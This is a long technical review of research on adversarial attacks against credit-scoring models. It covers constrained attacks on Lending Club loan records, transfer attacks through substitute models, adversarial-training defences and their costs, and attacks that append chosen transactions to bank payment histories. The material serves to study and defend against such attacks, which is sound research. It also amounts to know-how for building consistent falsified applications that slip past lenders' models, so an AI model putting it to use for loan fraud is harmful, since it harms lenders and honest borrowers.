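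The best example of a non-linear rule is the monthly instalment I, which follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

Suppose someone borrows 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months. Since (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.4308, the instalment is 10,000 · 0.014308 / 0.4308, or about 332.14 dollars. An attack that lowers the amount to 8,000 dollars without changing the instalment makes the record inconsistent, because the instalment on 8,000 dollars is 265.71. Extending the original loan to 60 months would also make the record inconsistent unless the instalment fell to 222.44 dollars.

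The lender, not the applicant, calculates the instalment, so a real application for 8,000 dollars would be consistent automatically. Simonetto points out that many rules in bank data come from how features are calculated. For example, a customer's smallest payment cannot exceed their average payment. An attack that changes the amount but not the instalment tests the model on a record that the lender's software would never produce.

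### From rules to penalties

As in the overdraft study, Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | absolute value of a − b |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny number |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of the two penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | smaller of the two penalties |

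In the false record above, the instalment is 332.14 and should be 265.71, so the penalty is 66.43. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* gives an example that combines several rows of the table. A loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the customer's open accounts must not outnumber all their accounts:

penalty = min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total).

A record with a term of 40 months and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. Unlike the language of the overdraft study, this one includes "or", which makes "if" rules possible because "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B".

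### Two ways to use the penalties

C-PGD (constrained projected gradient descent) is a white-box attack that subtracts the penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD tries to raise. For a loan x with true label y, it looks for the change δ that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where the ωᵢ are the rules. Each step then moves towards a wrong decision and towards a consistent record at the same time. Some penalties have a shape that gradients handle badly, with several separate low points. C-PGD leaves these out of the gradient and instead corrects the affected features after each step.

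MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm, like CoEvA2 in the overdraft study, and needs only the model's output probabilities. It minimizes three numbers: the predicted probability of default, the distance from the original loan and the total penalty. An attack succeeds if the probability is below the model's threshold, the distance is at most ε and the penalty is zero.

CoEvA2 added its objectives together with hand-picked weights. MoEvA2 keeps them separate and discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on all three objectives and better on one. In an invented example, three candidates obey every rule. A has a default probability of 0.30 at a distance of 0.10, B has 0.45 at 0.05, and C has 0.35 at 0.12. A has a lower default probability than C and is closer to the original, so C is discarded first. B has a higher default probability than A but is closer to the original, so both stay,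 and nobody has to choose how to weight probability against distance. When too many candidates remain, the algorithm keeps a varied selection.

The search starts from copies of the original loan, which satisfies all the rules, instead of from random values. New candidates inherit blocks of features from two parents, so if the parents are consistent, the candidates often are too.

### The first results

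Simonetto and colleagues attacked 4,000 bad loans with a budget of ε = 0.2. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD, PGD followed by a mathematical solver that looks for a consistent record nearby, and Papernot and colleagues' attack on decision trees.

| Model | Attack | Obeyed the rules | Changed the decision | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Neural network | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
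| Neural network | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Neural network | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Random forest | Papernot | 0% | 11.86% | 0% |
| Random forest | MoEvA2 | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% |

The attack has to apply the consistency rules from the start of its search, because repairing a record afterwards doesn't work. In most cases the solver found no consistent record close enough, and the network classified the few repaired records correctly.

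C-PGD both obeyed the rules and fooled the network for 9.85% of the loans. If the two outcomes were unrelated, the rate would have been about 13.6% (61.68% of 22.03%), so C-PGD's altered loans were less likely to fool the network when they obeyed the rules than when they broke them.

The rules only partly explain the gradient attacks' low success rates. PGD, which did not apply the rules, fooled the network on only 22% of the loans, while MoEvA2 satisfied them and fooled it on 97%. Many adversarial examples were therefore available, but the gradient attacks were poor at finding them. Doubling C-PGD's iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised its success rate only from 9.85% to 10.75%.

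The budget of 0.2 is too small to allow any change to some features, but it leaves room to change others. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the budget limits the straight-line distance across all 47. Switching a category, such as the purpose of the loan, changes two yes-or-no columns by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Changing the term from 36 to 60 months moves that feature across its whole range, a distance of 1. Both changes exceed the budget, so the successful attacks must have changed numbers such as amounts and counts.

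The real size of a change to a numeric feature depends on the maximum used to scale it. If incomes are scaled by the highest in the data, and that is 10 million dollars, an increase of 0.01 in the scaled value adds 100,000 dollars to an applicant's income. A loan officer would notice that increase, even though the measured distance is tiny.

### CAPGD repairs the gradient attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* set out to fix the gradient attack. Its new version, CAPGD, differs from C-PGD in four ways.

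- The size of the step adapts. It starts at 2ε, and the attack halves it at set checkpoints if the loss has risen in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last one, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
- After every step, CAPGD recalculates any feature that a rule defines exactly. If the step changed the loan amount, the attack works out the new instalment from the formula and writes it into the record.
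- It starts once from the original loan and once from a random point nearby, in case the first start leads to a dead end.
- Each step keeps some of the direction of the previous one, which smooths the path.

The recalculation matters most on the loan data. When CAPGD ran without it, TabNet, one of the networks tested, still refused 30.4% of the bad loans, compared with 6.3% under the full attack. Removing it made almost no difference on datasets of phishing links and hospital patients. The likely reason is that the loan rules include exact equations. A gradient step can bring the instalment close to the right value but will almost never match it to the cent, and even a small error breaks the rule.

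The paper compares CAPGD with an older attack, C-PGD, which fooled the five networks on almost no loans. The comparison is too harsh on C-PGD, which splits its run into seven stages and makes its steps ten times smaller at each new stage. Its inventors ran it for 1,000 iterations, but here it ran for only ten, so its steps shrank tenfold after every iteration and it barely moved from the original loan.

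CAPGD takes seconds and the MoEvA2 search is slower, so the paper combines them in CAA (constrained adaptive attack). CAA runs CAPGD on every loan, then MoEvA2 only on the loans for which CAPGD failed.

The tests covered the five neural networks that Simonetto also tried on the bank's transactions. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs the parts of an input against one another. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, which leaves most of them near zero. STG learns gates that switch off unneeded features, and VIME is first trained to fill in missing values. The budget this time was ε = 0.5. The paper reports the share of bad loans that each network still refuses after an attack. The table converts this into a success rate, the share of correctly refused loans that the attack got approved, and gives the running time in seconds.

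| Network | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 99.7% in 1 s | 98.8% in 50 s | 100% in 10 s |
| VIME | 96.1% in 1 s | 64.0% in 49 s | 96.4% in 13 s |
| TabNet | 90.7% in 4 s | 98.8% in 68 s | 99.4% in 23 s |
| TabTransformer | 61.0% in 5 s | 84.6% in 124 s | 88.6% in 83 s |
| STG | 16.4% in 3 s | 16.6% in 60 s | 19.3% in 57 s |

Without an attack, all five models reject between 66% and 70% of the bad loans, so a lender could not tell from ordinary tests that STG is much harder to fool than RLN. Even for STG, raising the attack budget ε from 0.5 to 1 cut the share of bad loans rejected under attack from 53.6% to 38.5%.

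CAA doesn't find every adversarial example either. For TabTransformer, running the search ten times longer made it less successful, which couldn't happen if the search always kept its best results. The paper attributes this to MoEvA2, which optimizes three objectives at once. When the population is full of candidates that are each best in some respect, the algorithm has to discard some of them, possibly including a working attack. Making the population ten times larger solved the problem but took 3.4 times as long. The figures in the table are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

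### When gradients are enough

On these loans, gradient attacks alone are enough against RLN and VIME. Against VIME, CAPGD was far more successful than the search and about 50 times faster. Against TabNet and TabTransformer, the search found many attacks that the gradient attack missed, although the rules were the same, so the shape of the network's output must also affect how well gradient attacks work.

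The number and type of rules matter even more. Another dataset describes computer network traffic, some of it from hijacked machines, and has 360 rules. CAPGD failed completely against all five networks on this dataset. MoEvA2 fooled TabNet every time, and with 1,000 generations instead of 100 it also fooled RLN and VIME nearly every time. Simonetto and colleagues had seen the same failure with C-PGD. They attribute it to each rule adding its own term to the gradient. With hundreds of terms pointing in different directions, the sum no longer gives the attack a useful direction to follow.

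An experiment with fewer rules supports this. Most of the 360 rules prevent one traffic statistic from exceeding another. With a tenth of those rules and no others, CAPGD cut the share of hostile traffic that TabNet caught from 96.1% to 43.0%. With half of them, the share fell only to 84.5%, and with all of them, to 95.3%.

But a single rule can also be enough to stop CAPGD. In the traffic data, two sums that together contain 90 features must be equal because both count the packets sent. CAPGD never succeeded even when this was the only rule. The instalment rule is also an exact equation, but one side is a single feature that the attack can recalculate from the others. An equation between two sums has no such feature, so CAPGD's repair step doesn't apply to it. Loan data suit gradient attacks because the data have few rules and the lender calculates the features that are hard to keep consistent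 from the rest.

### Tree models and borrowed attacks

Tree models have no useful gradient, so CAA can use only its search on them. The search scores about 10,000 candidates per loan, far more than any applicant could submit. An attacker can avoid both problems by using a neural network as a substitute model.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same loans in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. The table gives the share of bad loans that each model refuses without an attack, after CAA attacks it directly, and after it receives records that CAA built to fool VIME. XGBoost is a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, while TabPFNv2 and TabICL are pretrained models.

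| Target | No attack | Direct attack | Records built on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 8.8% |

The random forest looks like the second most robust model under direct attack, but records built against VIME fool it more often. It resisted the direct attack only because the search was weak. The gradient stage alone finds nearly all of CAA's successes against VIME, so gradients are in effect enough to fool a forest too, if the attacker has the right substitute model.

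The main difficulty for an attacker is choosing the right substitute model. The forest still refused 55.4% of the bad loans when the records were built on STG, and 39.2% when they were built on XGBoost. An outsider who cannot test many records on the real model would not know which substitute to choose. These substitutes were also trained on Lending Club's own data, whereas someone attacking a bank would have to find similar data.

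### Defences and what they cost

Simonetto and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to retrain the models on adversarial examples. Retraining the neural network on examples from MoEvA2 reduced that attack's success rate from 97.48% to 85.20%, while retraining it on examples from C-PGD reduced MoEvA2's success rate only to 94.90%. Retraining helped the random forest much more, as the comparison with the overdraft system showed.

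The second defence adds rules that records must satisfy. It takes two important features, such as income and loan amount, and creates a yes-or-no feature that is 1 if exactly one of them is at or above its average. The model is trained with this feature, and an attack that pushes income across its average must also flip the feature to keep the record consistent. This defence stopped C-PGD completely and reduced MoEvA2's success rate to 80.43% on the neural network and 19.73% on the random forest. With both defences, the rates were about 77% and 0.77%.

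The added rules probably would not stop a real applicant. The lender calculates the new feature from the form, just as it calculates the instalment, so an applicant who overstates their income gets a consistent record without trying. The rules mainly hinder a program that edits the finished record and has to find the right combination by chance. CAPGD's repair step would recalculate the feature. The jump at the average might still hinder a gradient attack, but *Constrained Adaptive Attack* did not test this defence.

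It tested adversarial training instead, alone and with extra synthetic loans from CTGAN, a network that learns to imitate a table of data. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended these tests to more than 200 models and five datasets, with a public leaderboard. The Lending Club loans are the only financial dataset.

Both papers measure robustness as the share of bad loans that a model still refuses under attack, so a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score. *TabularBench* also lists each model's accuracy without an attack, which lets us calculate the share of good borrowers it refuses. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of bad loans refused under CAA, and the second is the share of good borrowers refused without an attack.

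| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with synthetic loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0% / 37% | 63% / 39% | 54% / 46% |
| TabTransformer | 8% / 38% | 70% / 45% | 79% / 54% |
| VIME | 2% / 36% | 10% / 35% | 77% / 53% |
| STG | 54% / 36% | 12% / 6% | 81% / 58% |
| TabNet | 0% / 35% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

STG with synthetic loans is the best model by the first figure alone, but it refuses 58% of the people who would have repaid, too many for a lender to stay in business. Much of its apparent robustness comes from refusing more people. Adversarial training didn't cause this, since STG refused about as many good borrowers after ordinary training with the same synthetic loans.

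RLN with plain adversarial training is much more attractive. The training raised the share of bad loans it refused under attack from zero to 63%, and it turned away only two more good borrowers in every hundred. TabTransformer also improved a great deal, but the increase in good borrowers turned away was somewhat larger.

The collapse of STG and TabNet under adversarial training may be less serious than it looks. Adversarially trained TabNet approves every loan, but its ROC AUC fell from 0.722 to 0.656, so it can still rank borrowers to some extent. It approves every loan because all its scores are below the threshold, which a lender could lower. A fair comparison would set each model's threshold so that all the models refuse the same share of good borrowers before attacking them.

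*TabularBench* also warns against testing with attacks that ignore the rules, because among models with ordinary training, resistance to those attacks had no relation to resistance to attacks that obey the rules. A lender who chose among such models by the simpler test would be choosing more or less at random. No single method of generating extra training data worked best on every dataset. The simplest method, which mixes the features of two real records with the same outcome, was most often the best. But on the loan data, adding it to adversarial training lowered the share of bad loans that RLN refused under attack from 63% to 47%.

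### Pretrained models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are a newer kind of model, trained once on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender then gives the model up to about 10,000 past loans with their outcomes, and it scores new applications by comparing them with these loans, without further training.

Djilani and colleagues found that this does not make them harder to fool. Under CAA, they refuse about as few bad loans as XGBoost does, and STG still refuses far more than any of them. An attacker could even use one as a substitute, which takes little data and no training. On the loans, however, they were worse substitutes than VIME. The random forest still refused 30.8% of the bad loans when the records were built on TabPFNv2, compared with 6.5% when they were built on VIME.

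*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN scored higher on average than XGBoost under all eight disturbances it tried on about 49 datasets. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because the disturbances were changes such as added noise and poisoned data, not false applications that obey a lender's rules. TabPFN also led by 0.854 to 0.828 before any disturbance, and its lead hardly changed under most of them.

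Pretrained models allow a new defence that doesn't require retraining. Djilani and colleagues replaced some of the past loans the model uses for comparison with adversarial versions that kept their true outcomes. This raised the share of bad loans refused under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, and worked better than adjusting the model's weights. They report that an adversarially trained STG did better still, at 81.5%. But plain adversarial training left STG at 12%, so the 81.5% presumably comes from the version with synthetic loans, which refuses more than half of good borrowers.

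## Adversarial training of loan-scoring models

A lender that uses adversarial training has to choose which attacks to train on, but an applicant may use a different one. Researchers at the University of Twente therefore trained three loan-scoring models in six ways each and tested every version on one unaltered and four altered copies of the same loans. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, they conclude that training on one attack protects poorly against other kinds, and that training on a mixture gives the most balanced protection. However, their highest scores come from a flaw in the test, and a model trained this way could penalise honest applicants.

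### What the attacks could change

The three models are logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and an attention-based transformer like TabTransformer. The researchers started with 396,030 Lending Club loans, each either repaid or charged off. They trained each model once on ordinary records and five times on 80% ordinary and 20% altered records, with the altered records generated by FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, salt-and-pepper noise, or a combination of these.

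Six features are mutable: annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance on credit cards and other revolving credit, the share of that credit limit in use, the purpose of the loan, and the zip code. The gradient-based attacks apparently change only the first four, because loan purpose and zip code are categories, which can't change in small steps.

The study calls the four numbers self-reported, but only income clearly is. The balance and the share of credit in use probably come from a credit bureau, although an applicant can honestly lower both by paying off a card before applying. *Keras API Project*, a course exercise on what appears to be the same file, defines the debt ratio as monthly debt payments divided by self-reported monthly income, so overstating income also lowers the ratio. The attacks change income and the ratio separately and do not enforce the consistency rules that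 made a large difference in the earlier Lending Club tests.

FGSM and PGD can change each number by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw file includes an income of 8.7 million dollars. The researchers removed outliers before scaling but don't list the cut-off for income. Even if the highest remaining income were 250,000 dollars, a change of 0.1 would equal 25,000 dollars, a large misstatement for someone earning the median income of 64,000 dollars.

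DeepFool has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. For a linear model with score z and weights w, the shortest step to the boundary is −(z/‖w‖²)·w. The invented scoring model from the first section had z = 0.5, with weights of +2 for the amount requested and −4 for income. If the applicant can change only those two, ‖w‖² is 20 and the step is −0.05 for the amount and +0.10 for income. The applicant then asks for 22,000 euros instead of 24,000 and claims to earn 50,000 instead of 40,000. DeepFool lengthens the step by 2.5% to make sure the record crosses the boundary. If the boundary is curved, DeepFool treats the model as linear near the current record, takes a step and repeats.

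Salt-and-pepper noise, named after the white and black specks in a damaged photograph, changes loan data by setting some numbers to their lowest or highest value and swapping some categories for others. It needs no gradient and isn't designed to get a loan approved, so it resembles careless data entry more than an attack.

### Results without adversarial training

The transformer's ROC AUC fell from 0.905 on unaltered loans to 0.868 under FGSM and PGD, 0.864 under salt-and-pepper noise and 0.856 under DeepFool. The other two models started at about 0.90 and fell to between 0.855 and 0.878.

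These small drops in ROC AUC understate the harm to the lender. The transformer caught 75.9% of defaulters when their records were unaltered, 65.6% under FGSM and only 50.5% under DeepFool. DeepFool stops altering a record just past the decision boundary, so many defaulters get approved while still ranking as riskier than most good borrowers. ROC AUC measures only the ranking, so it changes little. The size of the drop under DeepFool is uncertain, because an appendix that averages over more runs gives 60.2% instead of 50.5%.

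### Training on one attack and testing with another

The table gives the transformer's ROC AUC. FGSM and PGD share a column because their results agree to three decimal places.

| Trained on | Unaltered | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
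| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training a loan-scoring model on FGSM or PGD examples helps a great deal against both attacks and somewhat against DeepFool, but not against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on salt-and-pepper noise gives no protection against the other three.

FGSM and PGD are almost the same attack here, so the transfer of protection between them, which the study counts as a success, is little evidence of how a model would handle a new kind of attack. FGSM is already exact for logistic regression, so PGD's 40 smaller steps end at the same record, and the published results for that model are identical.

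Mixed training is the best or close to the best in every column. Its results were weaker for the neural network, at 0.912 under FGSM compared with 0.952 for training on FGSM alone. The mixture contained every attack used in the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle an attack it wasn't trained on. Leaving one attack out of the mixture and testing the model on it would show this.

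The study reports that adversarial training did little harm to performance on unaltered loans and sometimes raised accuracy. Training on FGSM raised the transformer's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6%, but a lender might not welcome the change, because the model approved more people overall and the share of ordinary defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Since ROC AUC barely changed, this drop is mostly due to the position of the threshold, which the lender could adjust. With mixed training, the model caught 75.0% of ordinary defaulters.

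### Why trained models do better under attack

The FGSM-trained transformer scored higher on attacked loans (0.980) than on unaltered ones (0.901), although attacks are meant to make scoring harder. The researchers attribute this to FGSM and PGD shifting the mutable features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise.

That can only help if recognising the shift helps predict repayment, as it did in this test. The ordinary transformer approved 84.0% of good borrowers on the unaltered loans and the same share under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. These attacks push records towards approval, so the share would have risen if they had altered good borrowers' records too. Evidently they changed only the records of people who went on to default, so any altered record belonged to a defaulter. The FGSM-trained transformer caught 94.4% of the defaulters with altered records but only 68.4% of those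 with unaltered records.

In practice, applicants who would repay also adjust their answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. If only those 200 adjust their answers, every adjusted record belongs to someone who would default. If half of the 800 good borrowers also round up their income or pay off a card before applying, 400 of the 600 adjusted records belong to people who would repay. If everyone adjusts, the default rate among adjusted records is the same 20% as in the whole group, so recognising them doesn't help predict default.

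Of the attacks in the study, only salt-and-pepper noise clearly altered good borrowers' records as well, since the transformer's approval rate for them fell to 80.8%. Training on this noise raised ROC AUC under the attack only from 0.864 to 0.879. The comparison is imperfect because random noise also destroys information that training can't restore, but the large gains appear only where an altered record is itself a sign of a defaulter.

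The study doesn't specify whether the researchers rebuilt the attacks against each adversarially trained model. The logistic regression results rule this out for FGSM. After training on FGSM, logistic regression caught 71.0% of unaltered defaulters and 86.8% of altered ones. A fresh FGSM attack on logistic regression lowers the predicted risk of every record it changes, so it could not have raised the share of defaulters caught. The altered records must have come from an attack on another model, presumably the one with ordinary training. An attacker who studied the adversarially trained model would choose different changes, and the study offers no evidence on how well those would work.

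The same figures show that adversarial training changed the sign of at least one weight. Against logistic regression, FGSM shifts every defaulter's four numbers in the same directions and, except at the ends of the scale, by the same amounts. This shift lowers the risk predicted by the ordinary model but raises the risk predicted by the trained one. An applicant whose finances really improved by those amounts, perhaps through a pay rise and paid-off cards, would therefore get a worse score from the trained model than before the improvement. A lender could easily miss this, because adversarial training hardly changes the model's overall performance on unaltered loans.

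RLN's improvement in TabularBench, which cost few good borrowers their loans, is better evidence that adversarial training can work.

### Why the clean score is so high

The Twente models' ROC AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered loans is surprisingly high, since Simonetto and colleagues reached only 0.72 on Lending Club data. The Twente models may have used information recorded after the lender granted the loan, a common cause of inflated scores. K-Dense's *LendingClub OOT Default Prediction Report* (2026), an AI vendor's example analysis, lists payments received, recoveries and hardship flags among the fields that reveal a loan's outcome.

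The Twente feature list contains none of these. It covers the loan's terms, the applicant's details and their credit history. Lending Club's own grade and interest rate are on the list too, but the platform set both before the loan began.

The zip codes are a more likely cause. The file in *Keras API Project* has the same number of rows as the Twente data, the same shares of missing values and the same default rates by length of employment, so it is almost certainly the same file. Its first five rows place zip code 05113 in both South Dakota and West Virginia, but a real zip code could not be in both. LendingClub's own listings give only the first three digits. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, another copy of the exercise, describes the file as a "special version" with extra work for students. Someone seems to have made up the addresses. If they gave defaulters different zip codes from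 borrowers who repaid, a model could predict much of the outcome from the address.

The results fit this explanation. Salt-and-pepper noise is apparently the only attack that changes zip codes, and it lowered the transformer's ROC AUC from 0.905 to 0.864. The researchers repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another American peer-to-peer lender, using the applicant's state in place of the zip code. On those loans, the ordinary transformer's ROC AUC was 0.711, and the noise lowered it only to 0.708. Counting the defaults in each zip code of the Lending Club file would show whether the explanation is correct.

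If the zip codes reveal the outcome, the Lending Club results understate how vulnerable the models are, because the gradient-based attacks could not change the feature the models relied on most. The Prosper results would then be the better guide. On the Prosper loans, FGSM lowered the ordinary neural network's performance from 0.698 to 0.588, and DeepFool lowered it to 0.545, not much better than guessing. Logistic regression did better, at 0.666 under FGSM and 0.635 under DeepFool. *Security and robustness of automated credit decision algorithms*, a project at Aalborg University, similarly found logistic regression more robust than XGBoost, though less accurate.

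The test has the same flaw on the second dataset. The neural network trained on FGSM attacks scored 0.705 on unaltered Prosper loans and 0.811 on attacked ones, so it too apparently learned to spot altered records. The same training helped the transformer far less, raising its score under FGSM from 0.643 to 0.712.

### Other defences on credit data

Adversarial training can lose almost all its benefit when an attack alters the records of both good and bad borrowers. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network on an unnamed credit dataset. The attack could move each feature by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale. It pushed every record towards the wrong answer, making good borrowers look worse and defaulters look better.

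| | Ordinary training | Training on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, unaltered | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| ROC AUC under PGD | 0.658 | 0.666 |
| Calibration error under PGD | 0.081 | about 0.03 |

Adversarial training raised ROC AUC by 0.008 both with and without the attack, so the attack lowered the trained model's score by as much as it had lowered the ordinary model's. Training did improve calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual default rates. Better calibration helps a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk, but it doesn't help the lender tell good borrowers from bad ones. The abstract's claim that training recovers "a substantial amount" of the lost performance is overstated.

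Baviskar also reports that PGD raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 notional units. A loan's expected loss is its probability of default times the share of the loan lost in a default times the amount owed, and the portfolio's expected loss is the sum over all loans. If the probability comes from the model, as the design implies, the 5% is a change in the model's forecast, not money that attackers took.

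An invented group of five equal loans shows how the loss forecast can move the wrong way. Before the attack, four good borrowers each have a predicted default probability of 10% and one defaulter has 40%, for a total of 0.8 expected defaults. After the attack, the good borrowers are at 15% and the defaulter is at 30%, for a total of 0.9. The expected loss rises even though the defaulter looks safer. If applicants lied only to get a loan, the predicted loss would fall while the real loss rose. The paper has other weaknesses, including a reference with a placeholder instead of its identifying number, so its figures deserve less weight than those of the Twente study.

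Because a robust model may be worse on honest applications, Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2026) used two models in *Explaining to defend*. Their system computes SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. If the pattern looks like that of an altered record, the system sends the application to an adversarially trained model. The system was as robust under attack as adversarial training alone, and its ROC AUC on unaltered peer-to-peer loans was 0.0541 higher.

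The gain suggests that adversarial training alone had lowered performance on honest applications by about that much. In the later Twente study, which shares an author, Marcos Machado, the drop was at most 0.006 on the Lending Club loans and 0.017 on the Prosper loans, so a switch could have recovered much less. An attacker could also target the switch itself. Someone who knows how it works could look for changes that leave the SHAP values looking ordinary, so that the application goes to the weaker model.

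Applicants have the most freedom in the free-text part of an application. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2026) attacked models that read borrowers' own descriptions of their loans. Small wording changes that kept the meaning could substantially alter the prediction. A reworded description may still be true, so checking documents would not stop this attack.

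Adversarial training made these models more robust without making their predictions worse. Schwab and Kriebel also tried topic modelling, which summarises a description by the subjects it covers, and found it more stable and easier to interpret. Replacing "pay off my cards" with "clear my card debt" should barely change the summary. In their economic analysis, robust models reduced the mispricing of loans, which benefited both lenders and honest borrowers.

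## Sber's models of customer payment histories

The Lending Club attacks changed entries in a loan application, but some banks instead score a customer's payment history, which the customer can change by buying something. Researchers at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, and at the AI lab of Sber, a large Russian bank, tested such changes in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*. They added six chosen transaction records to the end of each customer's history. This changed 56% of a loan-default model's predictions when they had no access to the model, and 86% when they had full access. Both figures include good customers whom the model then classified as defaulters, so neither measures how often a bad borrower would get a loan.

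### Four tasks and three kinds of model

The team trained its own models on payment histories from three financial institutions. The models used each record's merchant category code and amount, and the team sorted the amounts into 100 size bands.

| Task | What the model predicts | Customers | Accuracy of the GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | Which of four age groups the customer is in | 29,973 | 56.2% |
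| Age 2 | The same, on other data | 6,886 | 66.3% |
| Client leaving | Whether the customer will leave the bank | 5,000 | 67.2% |
| Scoring | Whether the customer will default on a consumer loan | 332,216 | 86.2% |

Few people would gain from looking older to a bank, so the age tasks mainly test the method. Default prediction is the task on which an attacker could make money. The paper doesn't report how many customers defaulted, so the 86.2% accuracy is hard to judge. If 14% of them did, a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be about as accurate.

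The paper's figures for the default dataset are also inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. It reports 3.1 million transactions from 332,216 customers, or about nine each, but gives the average history as 268 records long. The discrepancy matters because six extra records change a history of nine far more than a history of 268.

The three kinds of model were a GRU, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the history to detect a pattern wherever it occurs. The team trained each target model on 65% of the data and a substitute model on the other 35%. In the black-box tests, the team built the attacks using only the substitute and then tried them on the target. In the white-box tests, it built them using the target itself.

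### Why the new purchases go at the end

A bank stores payments in chronological order. A customer can't delete old payments or insert new ones between them, but can always make another. In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) pointed out that someone who wants a better credit score can only add transactions, but they ran their additions-only test on news headlines. The later Sber study was, as far as its team knew, the first to attack payment histories by adding records at the end.

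The team also tested attacks that replace old records. Only someone with access to the bank's database could do that, so these results apply to attacks by insiders but not by customers.

Even adding purchases is harder in practice than in an experiment, because the customer has to find a business that matches the code the attack picks and spend money there. The study allows any code that occurs in the data, although some may represent payments that a given customer has no reason or means to make.

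### Stepping to the nearest merchant code

FGSM needs inputs that can change by small amounts, but merchant codes are separate categories, such as "pharmacy" or "bookshop", with no values in between. To calculate with these codes, the model first turns each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned during training. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, so the attack moves the embedding in the direction that raises the loss, finds the real code whose embedding is closest to the new point, and puts that code into the history.

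In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, a customer who would default adds a grocery purchase, after which the model's predicted probability of default is p = 0.80. As before, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so z is 1.39. The last record's contribution to z is 1.5 times the first coordinate of its embedding plus 0.5 times the second.

| Code | Embedding | Contribution to z | Distance from (−0.6, −0.1) |
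|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | (1.0, 0.2) | +1.60 | 1.63 |
| Grocery store | (0.4, 0.9) | +1.05 | 1.41 |
| Pharmacy | (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.45 | 0.71 |
| Bookshop | (−0.8, −0.7) | −1.55 | 0.63 |

The true label is default, so the gradient of the loss is (p − 1) · (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.3, −0.1), and both signs are negative. With ε = 1, the grocery embedding moves from (0.4, 0.9) to (−0.6, −0.1). No code has that embedding, and the closest is the bookshop's. If the customer buys a book instead of groceries, z falls by 2.60 to −1.21 and p falls to 0.23.

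The result depends on the step size, ε. With ε = 0.5, the embedding moves to (−0.1, 0.4), the closest code is the pharmacy, and p falls only to 0.47. With ε = 0.3, the closest code is still the grocery store, so nothing changes. The Sber team used ε = 1 and 30 steps.

Its plain FGSM attack picks a random record in the history and replaces it in this way, then repeats this with another record if more changes are needed. Concat FGSM first adds a fixed number of records to the end and changes only those. The sequential version adds and adjusts them one at a time. The simultaneous version adds several blank records and fills them all in together, so the choice of each record can depend on the others.

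An attacker with a substitute model may not need gradients. The default data contain 400 codes, so trying every code in each of six added places, one place at a time, takes only 2,400 calculations on the attacker's own computer. Trying all combinations would take about 4 · 10¹⁵. The team ran such a greedy search for comparison and reports that its other attacks did about as well, but the results tables omit the greedy search.

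### Sampling purchases that look normal

FGSM takes no account of whether a purchase fits the customer. To improve on this, LM FGSM adds a language model, trained on payment histories instead of text, that estimates how likely each record is given the ones before it. The attack accepts only codes that keep the *perplexity* of the history below a set limit. For a history of n records, perplexity is

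PP = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n),

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the whole history. A perplexity of 4 means that the records were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely codes.

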